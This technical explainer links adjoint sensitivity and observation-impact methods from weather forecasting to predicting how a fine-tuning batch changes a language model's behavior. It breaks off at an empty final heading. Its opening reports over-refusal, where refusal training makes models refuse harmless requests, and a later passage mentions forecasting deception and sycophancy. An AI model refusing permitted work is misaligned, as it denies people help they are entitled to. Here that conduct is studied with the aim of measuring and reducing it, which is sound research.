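# Predicting what a fine-tuning step will change in a language model with adjoint sensitivity methods

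## The question and the ideas it needs

Adjoint sensitivity analysis estimates how much one result of a long calculation would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. Meteorologists use it to judge how their observations affect a forecast. They start from a single number that describes the forecast, such as its error, and carry a gradient backward through the forecast model to the input data. Training a language model is also a long calculation, one that turns training examples into a model with certain behaviors. In principle, the same backward pass can estimate how a set of examples will change a behavior before anyone trains on them.

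A developer plans to train a language model on a thousand dangerous requests, each paired with a polite refusal. The model will presumably refuse dangerous requests more often afterwards. Will it also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process?

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, ran nearly this experiment. They trained three open models on a mixture of 1,000 refusal examples and 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smallest refused about 75%. But the refusal rate on harmless prompts that only look toxic also rose above 20%. During early and middle training, the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10% even on an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms.

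Spillover is a change in behavior on inputs that the training examples do not concern. Something like it appears in released models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a test with 61 malicious and 61 permitted cybersecurity requests, each attempted ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, compared with 76.60% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate on the permitted ones was lower, at 91.55% compared with 97.33%. Many things changed between the two models, so the drop can't be attributed to any one set of examples. The trade-off also doesn't seem fixed, since Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, refused 90.25% of the malicious requests in the same test and still succeeded on 99.64% of the permitted ones.

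The obvious way to find out what the thousand examples will do is to train a copy of the model on them and measure the result. For one set of examples, few methods are better. But if the developer wants to know which of the thousand examples cause the unwanted refusals, this could take a thousand training runs, each with one example left out. The adjoint calculation is well suited to this kind of problem.

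### Fine-tuning as a calculation

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples after a model's main training, usually to change how it behaves.

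The loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits the examples. Lu and colleagues used the standard loss for this kind of fine-tuning, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired response, averaged over examples. The loss on a single example is about 4.6 if the model assigns the desired refusal a probability of 1 in 100, and about 0.7 if the probability is 1 in 2.

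The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, controls the size of the move. In the simplest scheme, the change in the parameters is −η times the gradient.

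The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that has a memory. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as two moving averages, one of past gradients, which tracks their direction, and one of their squares, which sets a separate scale for each parameter. Two copies of a model with identical parameters can therefore take different steps on the same batch if their moving averages differ. Predicting the next step requires the optimizer's memory as well as the model's parameters. The trajectory is the sequence of these combined states from the start of training to the end.

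The last ingredient is a number for the behavior itself. A behavior measure, written φ, is a single number computed from the model that stands for one behavior, for instance the average log-odds that it refuses a fixed list of harmless requests. Like the loss, φ has a gradient with respect to the parameters. If an update changes the parameters by a small amount δ, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new value of φ:

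φ(θ + δ) ≈ φ(θ) + ∇φ(θ) · δ

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies each parameter's slope by that parameter's change and adds the results. The approximation treats a curved surface as if it were flat, which works close to the starting point. For example, if φ is the square of a single parameter whose value is 3, the slope there is 6. For a change of 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.6, and the true rise is 0.61. For a change of 1, it predicts 6 and the true rise is 7, so a change ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger. Ni and Talnikar (2019), in *Linear Range in Gradient Descent*, use the term "linear range" for the range of parameter changes over which such a linear prediction stays acceptably close to the truth.

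### Forward and backward through a chain

Training runs and weather forecasts are both chains of operations. For small enough changes, each operation acts like a matrix that turns a list of input changes into a list of output changes. Two operations are enough to show how the calculation works.

Suppose the developer has three training examples and can raise or lower the weight of each. Matrix A converts changes in the three weights into changes in two parameters. Matrix B converts those parameter changes into changes in two behavior measures, refusal of dangerous requests and refusal of harmless ones.

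```
A = [ 1  2  0 ]        B = [ 2   1 ]
    [ 0  1  3 ]            [ 1  -1 ]
```

A tangent-linear calculation starts with one change to the inputs and works forward. Raise the weight of the first example by one unit, which is the input (1, 0, 0). A turns it into (1, 0), and B turns that into (2, 1). So refusal of dangerous requests goes up by 2 and refusal of harmless ones by 1. The second example gives (2, 1) and then (5, 1). The third gives (0, 3) and then (3, −3). After three forward passes the developer has the whole picture:

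| Effect of one more unit of weight on | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 1 | 1 | −3 |

An adjoint calculation starts from one output and works backward. The row (0, 1) selects refusal of harmless requests. Multiplying it by B gives (1, −1), the sensitivity of that measure to each of the two parameters. Multiplying that by A gives (1, 1, −3), the whole bottom row of the table, in one pass. The top row takes a second pass, from (1, 0) through (2, 1) to (2, 5, 3).

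Both calculations give the same six numbers, because the product of a chain of matrices is the same whichever end one starts multiplying from. They differ in the amount of computation, since the tangent-linear calculation takes one pass per input change and the adjoint takes one pass per output. Three passes against two is a small difference, but with a thousand examples and two behavior measures it becomes a thousand against two. For a developer with one fixed batch and a thousand behaviors to check, the tangent-linear calculation is better instead, because a single forward pass gives the first-order change in all of them.

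Once the adjoint pass has produced its row, evaluating any combination of changes takes almost no further compute. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Adjoint sensitivity* entry defines the sensitivity as a gradient of one measure of the forecast, whose inner product with any perturbation gives the first-order change in that measure. In the example above, raising all three weights by 0.1 changes refusal of harmless requests by 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.1.

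The adjoint is less exact than a rerun of the full forecast with one input changed. According to lecture slides from NASA, the rerun gives the exact response of every aspect of the forecast to that one change, while the adjoint gives linearized estimates of how one measure would respond to any possible change. The fine-tuning equivalent of the rerun is a trial run. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, the standard introduction for meteorologists, recommends the adjoint over reruns as the more efficient way to estimate sensitivity.

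Ni and Talnikar wrote out both calculations for a layered neural network, proved that they agree, and showed that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient of the loss, is a special case of the adjoint. Anyone who trains a neural network therefore already runs an adjoint calculation at every step, with the loss as the output and the parameters as the inputs. Predicting the effect of fine-tuning data takes a longer chain of derivatives, from the training examples to a measure of behavior, and a run of a thousand updates adds a thousand steps to it. The actual matrices would be far too large to store, so software computes their products with vectors directly.

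### Looking back and looking ahead

Three questions about a training example are easy to confuse: what it did in a finished run, what would have happened without it, and what it will do in a run that has not started.

TracIn, a well-known attribution method, estimates a training example's effect roughly by adding up how much each step that used the example changed the model's behavior. This sum does not measure what would have happened without the example, because removing the example also changes every later step. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) shows that TracIn leaves out a first-order term for this dependence of later steps on earlier ones.

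The two answers can even have opposite signs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, studied reinforcement learning, where a program learns from its own attempts at a task. The task here was landing a simulated spacecraft. They removed single samples from training and tracked the effects over a growing number of rounds. Some samples that looked harmful at first helped in the long run.

This report addresses a different problem, predicting what a batch will do if the developer uses it. Most existing tools are retrospective. Once weather centers can check a forecast, they compute observation impact, the estimated contribution of an observation to the forecast's error. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would differ if one example had counted slightly more or less in training.

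Predicting the effect of a single update before making it takes no extra work, because the model, the optimizer's memory and the batch already exist. For a longer run, the backward pass has to go through states that training has not reached yet, so the forecaster has to simulate or assume them. Any forecast for a batch also depends on the particular course of training that follows the batch. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained small language models on number sequences written by an owl-biased model, then continued training along three engineered routes without any owl-biased data. The same earlier difference in training changed the owl measure by −0.658 on one route, +0.008 on another and +0.658 on the third.

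Some methods predict the effects of fine-tuning without using gradients. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has an AI system read a fine-tuning dataset and estimate the probability that training on it would meaningfully increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. Its forecasts were well above chance, but not yet accurate enough to guide the choice of training data reliably. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts rates of unintended behavior before training. For one model, its method correctly predicted that a hidden behavior would become more common, which simpler baselines missed entirely. However, it predicted a rate of 23.20%, and the rate after fine-tuning was 63.40%.

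### Getting the order right

Whether such a prediction is useful depends on what the developer needs. Someone choosing among candidate batches may only need to know which would cause the most unwanted refusals, and a correct ranking is enough for that. This is one reason researchers usually report fidelity, the match between predicted effects and those they measure by training with changed data, as a rank correlation.

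The usual version is Spearman's. Replace each predicted effect by its rank, do the same for the measured effects, and compare the two sets of ranks. With no ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and unrelated rankings average 0. Suppose a method predicts that five batches will raise harmless refusals by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and the measured increases are 4, 11, 9, 16 and 30. Only the second and third batches are out of order, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

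The score is high even though the predictions were three to six times too small. It would still be 0.9 if 10 were subtracted from every prediction, which would make the method forecast a *fall* in refusals for all five batches. Either set of predictions would badly mislead a developer who has to keep refusals of harmless requests under 5%.

Scores also depend heavily on the test. In two simulated robot-control tasks, Liu, Tang and colleagues summed the predicted effects over subsets of the training data, then removed those subsets and retrained. Their method reached rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Xu reports an average of 0.892 on a language model with about a billion parameters, but the task was to predict how six different continuations of training would change the effect of one earlier difference. With only six items, a ranking that has two separate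 pairs of neighbors swapped still scores 0.886. The gap between 0.892 and 0.22 therefore doesn't show that Xu's method is better.

### Whether the method already exists

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to December 2026 found no paper that applies the weather centers' observation-impact method to fine-tuning under that name. Xu uses the closest wording, "discrete-time adjoint sensitivity analysis" of fine-tuning runs, but credits optimal control and automatic differentiation and cites no weather research.

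Meteorologists have already linked some of these methods to neural networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) credits Geer (2021) with noting that the tangent-linear and adjoint models of weather forecasting are equivalent to backpropagation in neural networks. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies the observation-impact idea to GraphDOP, a machine-learned weather model, and maps how strongly a 12-hour temperature forecast for the Kerguelen Islands depends on particular satellite readings given to the model as input. The study repeats the map at three stages of the model's training but does not trace anything back to the training data.

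Machine learning uses other names for these components. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how a single gradient update on one fine-tuning example changes a simplified description of a model's refusal behavior. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for training data attribution, includes LESS, which compares the gradient of a chosen target with the update that an example would cause under Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. It also includes AdamW-influence, which follows that update through the rest of training by working backward over the stored steps, as an adjoint model does in meteorology.

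## How weather centers estimate what an observation did to a forecast

Weather centers start each forecast from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. They make this estimate by correcting an earlier forecast, usually six hours old, with the observations that have come in since. Meteorologists call the earlier forecast the "background", the corrected estimate the "analysis", and the correction process "data assimilation".

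Langland and Baker, two scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found a way to estimate how much each of those observations improved or worsened the next forecast. Most later work on the question starts from the formula in their 2004 paper, *Estimation of observation impact using the NRL atmospheric variational data assimilation adjoint system*.

### The calculation step by step

Suppose the background puts the temperature at a station at 3 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 1. The difference, −2, is the innovation. The assimilation system doesn't simply replace 3 with 1, because thermometers have errors too. It moves part of the way:

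x_a = x_b + Kd

Here x_b is the background, x_a is the analysis, d is the list of innovations, and K is a matrix of weights called the gain. *Diagnostics for Evaluating the Impact of Satellite Observations* (Baker and Langland, 2007) gives the gain as K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹. B describes the expected errors of the background, R describes those of the observations, and H converts the model's variables into the quantities that instruments measure. For one directly measured number, the gain reduces to B/(B + R), so an observation as reliable as the background moves the analysis halfway from the background to the observed value.

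The method then uses two forecasts for the same moment, one started from the analysis and one from the background. If the observations came in at midnight and the target is the following midnight, the first is a 24-hour forecast. The second is in effect a 30-hour forecast, because the background is itself a six-hour forecast. The two differ only because the first includes the latest observations.

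Next comes a measure of error. A day later the center has a new analysis, which it treats as the truth, and it scores each forecast f with

e = (f − t)ᵀ C (f − t)

where t is the later analysis and C is a matrix of weights. The weights turn errors in wind, temperature and surface pressure into a common unit, energy per kilogram of air. Subtracting the two scores gives the combined effect of all the observations. It does not show how much of that effect belongs to each one.

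To split the total, use the fact that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), with a and b as the errors of the two forecasts. The sum a + b is known once the center has scored both forecasts. The difference a − b is what the observations did to the forecast, and to first order it equals the innovations multiplied by the gain and then by the linearized forecast model. So the software can start from the known forecast errors and run backward, first through the adjoint of the forecast model to the time of the observations, then through the adjoint of the assimilation system to the observations themselves. The last step multiplies the result by the innovations:

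δe = ⟨Kᵀg, d⟩, with g = M_bᵀC(f_b − t) + M_aᵀC(f_a − t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δe | Estimated change in forecast error caused by the observations (negative if they helped) |
| d | The innovations, one number per observation |
| K | The gain, which turns innovations into corrections to the model's variables |
| Kᵀ | The transpose of K, which is the adjoint of the assimilation system |
| g | The sensitivity of the forecast error to the model's variables at the starting time |
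| ⟨ , ⟩ | Inner product |
| f_a, f_b | The forecasts that start from the analysis and from the background |
| t | The later analysis, treated as the truth |
| C | The weights in the error measure |
| M_aᵀ, M_bᵀ | The adjoint of the forecast model, linearized along each of the two forecasts |

In a small example, two thermometers measure the same temperature. The background is 3, thermometer A reads 1 and thermometer B reads 5, so the innovations are −2 and 2. The system treats A as more reliable and gives the two readings weights of 0.5 and 0.25, which makes the analysis 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The forecast model doubles its starting value, so it predicts 5 from the analysis and 6 from the background. The next day's analysis is 4, so the squared error is 1 with the observations and 4 without them, and the true δe is −3.

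In the backward calculation, g is 2 × (6 − 4) + 2 × (5 − 4) = 6. Multiplying g by the weights gives a sensitivity of 3 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying these sensitivities by the innovations gives −6 for A and +3 for B, which add up to −3. A improved the forecast, while B made it worse.

Sensitivity alone does not show how much an observation changed a forecast. Baker and Langland point out that an observation with a large sensitivity has almost no impact if the background forecast had already predicted its value, because its innovation is then zero.

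The sum is exact in the example because doubling is linear. A real forecast model is nonlinear, and its adjoint usually leaves out some of the physics. Baker and Langland compared the estimated total with the directly computed one for the Navy's forecasts from mid-November 2006 to early January 2007. On average the estimate recovered about 85% of the true change, and it followed the day-to-day variations closely. They attribute the shortfall mainly to convection and other moist processes missing from the linearized model. They also say that the linear approximation generally limits the forecast length to three days or less. However, Langland reported relatively good accuracy even at 72 hours in an early two-page description, *Estimation of Observation Value Using the NAVDAS Adjoint System*.

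Gelaro, Langland and Todling report in *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates* that the method takes about as much computation as running the analysis and forecast once more. A center can then add up the observations' contributions by instrument, region or satellite channel.

### Why the first-order estimate was twice too large

The formula for g uses the errors of both forecasts. A plain first-order estimate would use only the slope at the starting point, so it would double the first term of g and drop the second.

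Gelaro and colleagues compared first-, second- and third-order estimates using a NASA forecasting system for each day of July 2005. The observations improved the 24-hour forecast every day. The first-order estimate overstated the improvement by roughly a factor of two, while the second- and third-order estimates came within about 15% of the true value overall. Langland and Baker's formula is third-order in this classification.

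A simple example reproduces the factor of two. Suppose the error is e = x², and the observations move x from 1 to 0. The slope of x² at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the change is 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true change of −1. The estimate is too large because it uses a slope of 2 for the whole distance, while the actual slope falls steadily from 2 to 0. Langland and Baker's formula in effect averages the slopes at the two ends, which gives a slope of 1 and the correct change of −1.

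In *First-order and higher-order approximations of observation impact*, Trémolet (2007) traced the factor to the same two conditions: the error measure is quadratic, and the analysis lies near its minimum.

The first-order estimate can be twice the true change even when the observations leave most of the forecast error in place, as they do in practice. In the NASA system, Gelaro and Zhu (2009), in *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments (OSEs)*, found that the forecast from the background had an error only about 35% larger than the forecast from the analysis. For the factor of two to appear, the error only has to be near its minimum along the direction in which the observations push the forecast. Suppose the error has a second component that the observations don't change, so that e = x² + y² with y = 1.7. Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers e from 3.89 to 2.89,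 about the same proportion as in the NASA system, but the first-order estimate is still −2 and the true change is still −1.

Gelaro (2009) calls halving the first-order estimate tempting but dangerous if the forecast is poor, in a set of slides with the same title as the paper, *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates*. Suppose the observations overshoot and move x from 1 to −1. The first-order estimate is −4 and half of it is −2, but the true change is zero.

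The error mattered much less for comparing instruments. The same slides show that in July 2005 the first- and third-order estimates gave different totals but assigned nearly the same share to each type of observation, so a center that only wanted a ranking could have used either.

The better formula also makes the individual contributions harder to interpret. The forecast from the analysis depends on all the observations, so g does too, and the number assigned to one observation partly depends on the others. Gelaro and colleagues report that this effect was apparently small for large groups of observations and global error measures, but that nobody has shown it to be negligible in general.

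### Helpful and harmful observations

The observations reliably improve the forecast as a group, but many of them don't improve it individually. Gelaro and colleagues compared NASA's system with the Navy's for January 2007 and found that only about 50 to 54% of observations reduced the forecast error. Most of the total improvement came from observations with moderate innovations, each of which helped a moderate amount. The few with very large innovations contributed less.

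Some of this is unavoidable because observations have random errors, so even a good instrument sometimes pulls the analysis the wrong way. If the background and a single observation are equally accurate, with independent, normally distributed errors, the analysis halfway between them is more accurate than the background about 65% of the time. Todling, in *Comparing Two Approaches for Assessing Observation Impact*, cites theoretical work that predicts 60 to 65% of observations should help. In NASA's system for December 2011, Todling found that roughly 50% helped the 24-hour forecast, but the share was 60 to 65% for most instruments when the test was whether the analysis fit the observations better than the background did. The assimilation step therefore seems to perform about as well as theory predicts, and the shortfall seems to come from the forecast or how it is scored.

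A center can't learn much from a single harmful observation, but it can learn more from a source that persistently does harm. In early 2006 the Navy's statistics showed that wind estimates from the Japanese satellite MTSAT were repeatedly making southern hemisphere forecasts worse. Baker and Langland describe how the Navy removed the winds measured more than 39 degrees from the point directly below the satellite and reran its system for about six weeks. Five-day forecasts gained around three hours of useful range in both hemispheres. The group that produced the winds then found that each line of the satellite's scan was missing a time stamp, which made the wind speeds increasingly wrong toward the south. After the group fixed this, the winds' effect on forecasts returned to normal.

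Scientists at the same laboratory also computed, for one week of August 2006, how each channel of two satellite instruments affected the forecast error. The instruments were AIRS, which measures infrared radiation, and AMSU, which measures microwaves. The scientists removed the channels that had increased the error, along with those sensitive to ozone and water vapor, and reran the week. Most of the remaining channels now reduced the error. But some that had reduced it in the first run increased it in the second, and Baker and Langland write that they don't know why.

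### Leaving an instrument out

Weather centers traditionally judge an instrument with a data-denial experiment. The center leaves out the instrument's data, reruns the whole assimilation and forecasting system for several weeks, and measures how much worse the forecasts become. Gelaro and Zhu did this eight times for January 2006 and July 2005. They removed AIRS, weather balloons, aircraft reports, satellite winds, ocean surface winds from the QuikSCAT satellite, and AMSU-A microwave data from one, two and three satellites, each in a separate experiment. They compared the results with adjoint estimates from a single run that included all the data.

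The two methods measure different things, and their results can differ widely, as the thermometer example shows. The adjoint method estimated that thermometer A reduced the error by 6. A had a weight of 0.5, and B and the background had 0.25 each, so without A, B and the background each get a weight of 0.5. The analysis then moves from 3 to 4 and the forecast becomes 8. The squared error rises by 15, from 1 to 16, because B gains influence when A is removed.

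Gelaro and Zhu therefore compared percentages. For the adjoint method they used each instrument's share of the total error reduction. For the denial experiments they used the percentage by which the forecast error grew without the instrument. Outside the tropics the two agreed well for most instruments. There were two main exceptions:

- Satellite winds mattered considerably more in the denial experiments than in the adjoint estimates.
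- Removing all three AMSU-A instruments during the southern winter damaged the system so badly that the forecast error there sometimes doubled. The adjoint estimate gave no sign of a collapse on that scale. With only one or two of the instruments removed, the methods agreed.

In the tropics, the denial percentages were much larger than the adjoint shares for every instrument and exceeded 50% for several of them. Adjoint shares must add up to 100%, so they can't all be that large. After Gelaro and Zhu rescaled both sets to the same total, the relative contributions mostly matched.

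This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two percentages have different denominators. If Gelaro and Zhu had also divided the denial results by the total error reduction, those percentages would have been nearly three times as large. Another difference works in the opposite direction. In a denial experiment the instrument is missing from every cycle, so the background gradually loses what the instrument contributed on earlier days. The adjoint estimate covers one cycle at a time and takes the background as given. To separate the two effects, Gelaro and Zhu repeated three of the experiments with the background from the full system. This removed between two thirds and four fifths of the global effect. The match with the adjoint percentages improved for satellite winds but became much worse for balloons and AMSU-A. The methods agree on which instruments matter most, but these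 experiments don't show that they agree on the size of each instrument's effect.

Gelaro and Zhu also ran the adjoint calculation inside the denial experiments, to see how the remaining instruments responded when one was missing.

| Removed | Instrument affected | Share with all data | Share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMSU-A (global, January 2006) | AIRS | just over 10% | almost 20% |
| AIRS (global, January 2006) | AMSU-A | 24% | 33% |
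| Balloons (global, January 2006) | Aircraft | 13% | 22% |
| Satellite winds (tropics, July 2005) | Balloons | 28% | 47% |
| Balloons (tropics, July 2005) | Satellite winds | 15% | more than 30% |
| AMSU-A (tropics, July 2005) | AIRS | 19% | 37% |
| Satellite winds (tropics, July 2005) | AIRS | 19% | slightly harmful |

Each increase is partly arithmetic, because the remaining shares must again add up to 100%. If the other instruments had divided AMSU-A's 24% in proportion to their own shares, AIRS's share would have risen from 10% to about 13%. It rose to almost 20%, so the two instruments must supply largely the same information, and each looks less valuable when the other is present.

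The last row shows the opposite kind of dependence. AIRS mainly measures temperature, and the assimilation system infers wind changes from it using a relationship that works poorly near the equator. Gelaro and Zhu suggest that direct wind measurements normally limit the errors in these inferred winds, and that without them AIRS makes the forecast slightly worse. An adjoint estimate from the full system shows a sizable benefit from AIRS, 19%, but doesn't reveal that this benefit depends on the wind measurements.

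### Choosing what counts as error

All of these shares also depend on the error measure. Todling computed observation impact for August 2007 with several measures. Balloons, AMSU-A and AIRS were about equally important under a measure that weighted the lower atmosphere most heavily. When the measure gave more weight to the stratosphere, AMSU-A dominated, and aircraft swapped places in the ranking with HIRS, an older infrared instrument.

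Neither of these measures included humidity, and AMSU-B, an instrument that mainly senses moisture, had almost no impact under either. Under a third measure that included humidity, its contribution was no longer negligible. With the first two measures, the humidity gradient started at zero in the backward pass, and the simplified adjoint model had no moist processes that could make it nonzero. Todling concludes that the ranking of instruments is "a rather subjective matter."

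Using a later analysis as the truth causes a separate problem, because the analysis comes from the same model and assimilation system as the forecast, so the two tend to share errors. Todling scored forecasts against both later analyses and later observations, and found that every type of instrument had a larger estimated impact when analyses were used.

An observation's impact depends partly on the system that uses it, so two centers can get different results even with the same measure. In the January 2007 comparison, AMSU-A, satellite winds, balloons and commercial aircraft improved forecasts the most in both the NASA and Navy systems. But wind speeds from SSMI, a microwave instrument, slightly reduced the error in the Navy's system and moderately increased it in NASA's.

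### Attempts to look ahead

The error measure contains t, the later analysis, so the method can only be applied in retrospect. A center that issues a forecast on Monday can't compute δe for Monday's observations until Tuesday's analysis exists.

Some adjoint calculations don't have this restriction. The output can be any smooth function of the forecast, such as the predicted air pressure at the center of a storm. The weather center can calculate how each observation changed that value as soon as the forecast is ready, but it can't yet tell whether the change improved the forecast.

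Meteorologists tried to use sensitivities of this kind to decide where to observe next. In FASTEX, a 1997 field campaign on Atlantic storms, they looked for regions where small errors in the starting state would grow into large forecast errors, and sent aircraft there to take extra measurements. Baker and Langland report that the extra data improved some forecasts and degraded others. They attribute the mixed results partly to the targeting methods, which did not account for how the assimilation system would use the new observations or what other observations were nearby.

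Preparations for the campaign also led to the missing component, the adjoint of the assimilation system (Kᵀ in the formula). Roger Daley, a visiting scientist at the laboratory, derived its equations in 1996. In idealized experiments with it, the best place for an observation was not always where the forecast was most sensitive. Isolated observations, and those at the edge of a well-observed area, got more weight in the analysis and could therefore matter more. In one experiment, even a dense network of observations had almost no effect on the sensitive pattern, because the assimilation system assumed that errors in the background were spread over larger areas. *Observation impact during the North Atlantic TReC-2003* (Langland, 2005) later applied the complete method to a similar campaign, after the flights had ended, and evaluated the targeted measurements together with the regular ones.

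Another approach is to shorten the wait before an observation's impact can be estimated. Hotta and colleagues (2017), in *Proactive QC*, used observation impact for quality control, identifying observations that harm the forecast and removing their influence. They used an ensemble version of the method, which needs no adjoint model. It measures how differences at the observed locations correlate with differences in the later forecast across a set of slightly different forecasts. These correlations replace the backward pass through the model. With few forecasts, some correlations arise by chance, so users have to limit each observation's influence to the area around it.

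Studies of observation impact have commonly scored forecasts after only 6 to 24 hours, according to Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2026) in *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations*. They also cite a warning from Hotta and colleagues that the impact estimate describes the innovation, which is the difference between the observation and the background forecast, and not the observation itself. A good measurement can therefore look harmful if the fault lies in the model or the background.

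A center has to score the forecasts at a later time than the observations. If it scored them at the moment of the observations, with its own analysis as the truth, the forecast from the analysis would have an error of zero by definition, so the observations as a whole would necessarily appear to have helped. The observations with the largest innovations would tend to get the most credit, and these may well be the faulty ones.

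Kawasaki and Kotsuki wanted to judge new observations without rerunning the forecast model. This would help researchers who develop an instrument and can download a weather agency's forecasts but can't run its model. The assimilation step produces an analysis as a weighted combination of the existing ensemble members. Their "preemptive" method applies the same weights to the forecasts those members have already produced. In a linear model, this gives the same result as running a new forecast from the analysis. In a nonlinear model, it is an additional approximation.

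Kawasaki and Kotsuki tested the method on the Lorenz-96 model, a ring of 40 variables that imitates the chaotic behavior of weather. By convention, one step of the model represents six hours. Each variable had an observation with a typical error of 0.5, except for the tenth, whose error was 2, but the assimilation system assumed the same error for all 40. They made 3,651 estimates, one per day over ten simulated years, and compared the averages with those of the standard ensemble method. The two sets of averages were similar up to about 96 hours and gradually diverged after that.

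A second experiment was closer to the intended use. The system already had 32 observations, and eight new ones arrived, two of them faulty. Using all eight made the forecast worse than using none. The preemptive method identified both faulty observations and could then remove them and update the forecast, again without running the model. The updated forecast was about as accurate as a full rerun for the first two days. The method's estimates of the faulty observations' impact matched those of the standard method up to about 48 hours.

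The preemptive method saves a model run, but it still scores the forecast against a reference state at the later time, so despite its name it does not predict whether an observation will help. The reference can be the true state, which is known only in a simulation, or a later analysis. In the first experiment, the choice of reference affected the results. With the analysis as the reference, the faulty tenth observation looked helpful at six hours. At 24 hours it looked harmful, but less so than with the true state as the reference. The results were similar for the two references only at 96 hours, which is also about when the preemptive method's results begin to differ from the standard method's.

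The test was also easy in some respects, because the faulty observations had errors four times as large as the system assumed and the forecast model had no errors. Kawasaki and Kotsuki expect the method to work less well in the real atmosphere, especially where moist convection makes the dynamics strongly nonlinear, and they present it as a preliminary check before a full evaluation.

### Gradients from AI weather models

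Writing the adjoint of a conventional weather model is hard work, but a neural network already has one in backpropagation. The sensitivity maps for GraphDOP came from a gradient computed this way. Because GraphDOP takes satellite readings directly as input, one backward pass computes the forecast's sensitivity to them, which takes two passes in Langland and Baker's method.

Such gradients may not describe the atmosphere, because a network can learn to predict the next state well without learning how that state would change if the current one were different. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simpler system, a simulated layer of fluid in which heat drives rising plumes. They trained four types of network on the same simulations. All four forecast the flow well,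 with average relative errors staying below about 0.12 over 100 steps.

The researchers then used each network's gradient to compute how the average temperature in a small target region, 20 steps ahead, depended on the starting state. They compared the result with the adjoint of the simulation.

| Network | Forecast accuracy (rank) | Average relative error of sensitivities | Average similarity of pattern (1 = identical) |
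|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | near 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | near 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | near 0.3 |

Three of the four networks produced sensitivity maps with a relative error above 1, which is the error of a map with zero sensitivity everywhere. The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the worst forecaster. The true sensitivity formed one continuous band along the path of the incoming fluid, while the Swin Transformer's broke up into patches of positive and negative values.

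This is one idealized, two-dimensional flow, for which Chen and colleagues had an exact adjoint to compare with. They had no exact adjoint for a network that predicts El Niño, so they checked whether the network's sensitivities were consistent across events, agreed with known precursors of El Niño, and predicted how the network's output changed when they altered its input.

They also checked the gradients of the four fluid networks by running each network forward from slightly altered starting states. Each gradient closely predicted how its network responded, even for the networks whose sensitivities looked nothing like the fluid's. So the backward pass had differentiated the networks correctly, and the errors were in what the networks had learned.

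## Predicting the effect of a single fine-tuning step

The gradients of the AI weather models were accurate measures of the networks' sensitivities but often poor estimates of the atmosphere's. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer wants to predict how the network itself will respond. A single step is also the easiest case, because everything needed for the prediction is available before the step.

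### The formula and its split

The optimizer turns g, the gradient of the batch's loss, into a change in the parameters:

δ = −η P g

Here η is the learning rate and P is a matrix that rescales the gradient. In plain gradient descent, P changes nothing. In Adam and AdamW it gives each parameter its own scale. Putting δ into the first-order expansion of a behavior measure φ gives the predicted change:

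Δφ ≈ −η ∇φᵀ P g

The loss on a batch is usually the mean of the losses on its B examples, so g is the mean of their gradients g₁ to g_B. The prediction is then a sum with one term per example:

Δφ ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_B, where cᵢ = −(η/B) ∇φᵀ P gᵢ

This is the formula behind TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They point out that there is no obvious way to divide the exact change among the examples in a batch. The first-order change is easy to divide because it is linear in the gradient.

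Pruthi and colleagues used the loss on a test example as the output. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, applied the formula to instruction tuning and noted that any other objective can replace the loss. The objective must have a gradient, so one can use the log-odds of refusing but not a count of refusals in sampled responses.

The developer can also estimate every cᵢ by nudging the parameters very slightly in the direction P∇φ, which makes the model refuse a little more, and comparing each example's loss before and after the nudge. Training on example i will make the model refuse more if the nudge makes that example's response more probable, and refuse less if the nudge makes it less probable. This works because the nudge's effect on the response's probability and the example's effect on refusal depend on the same inner product.

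### Three examples and two behaviors

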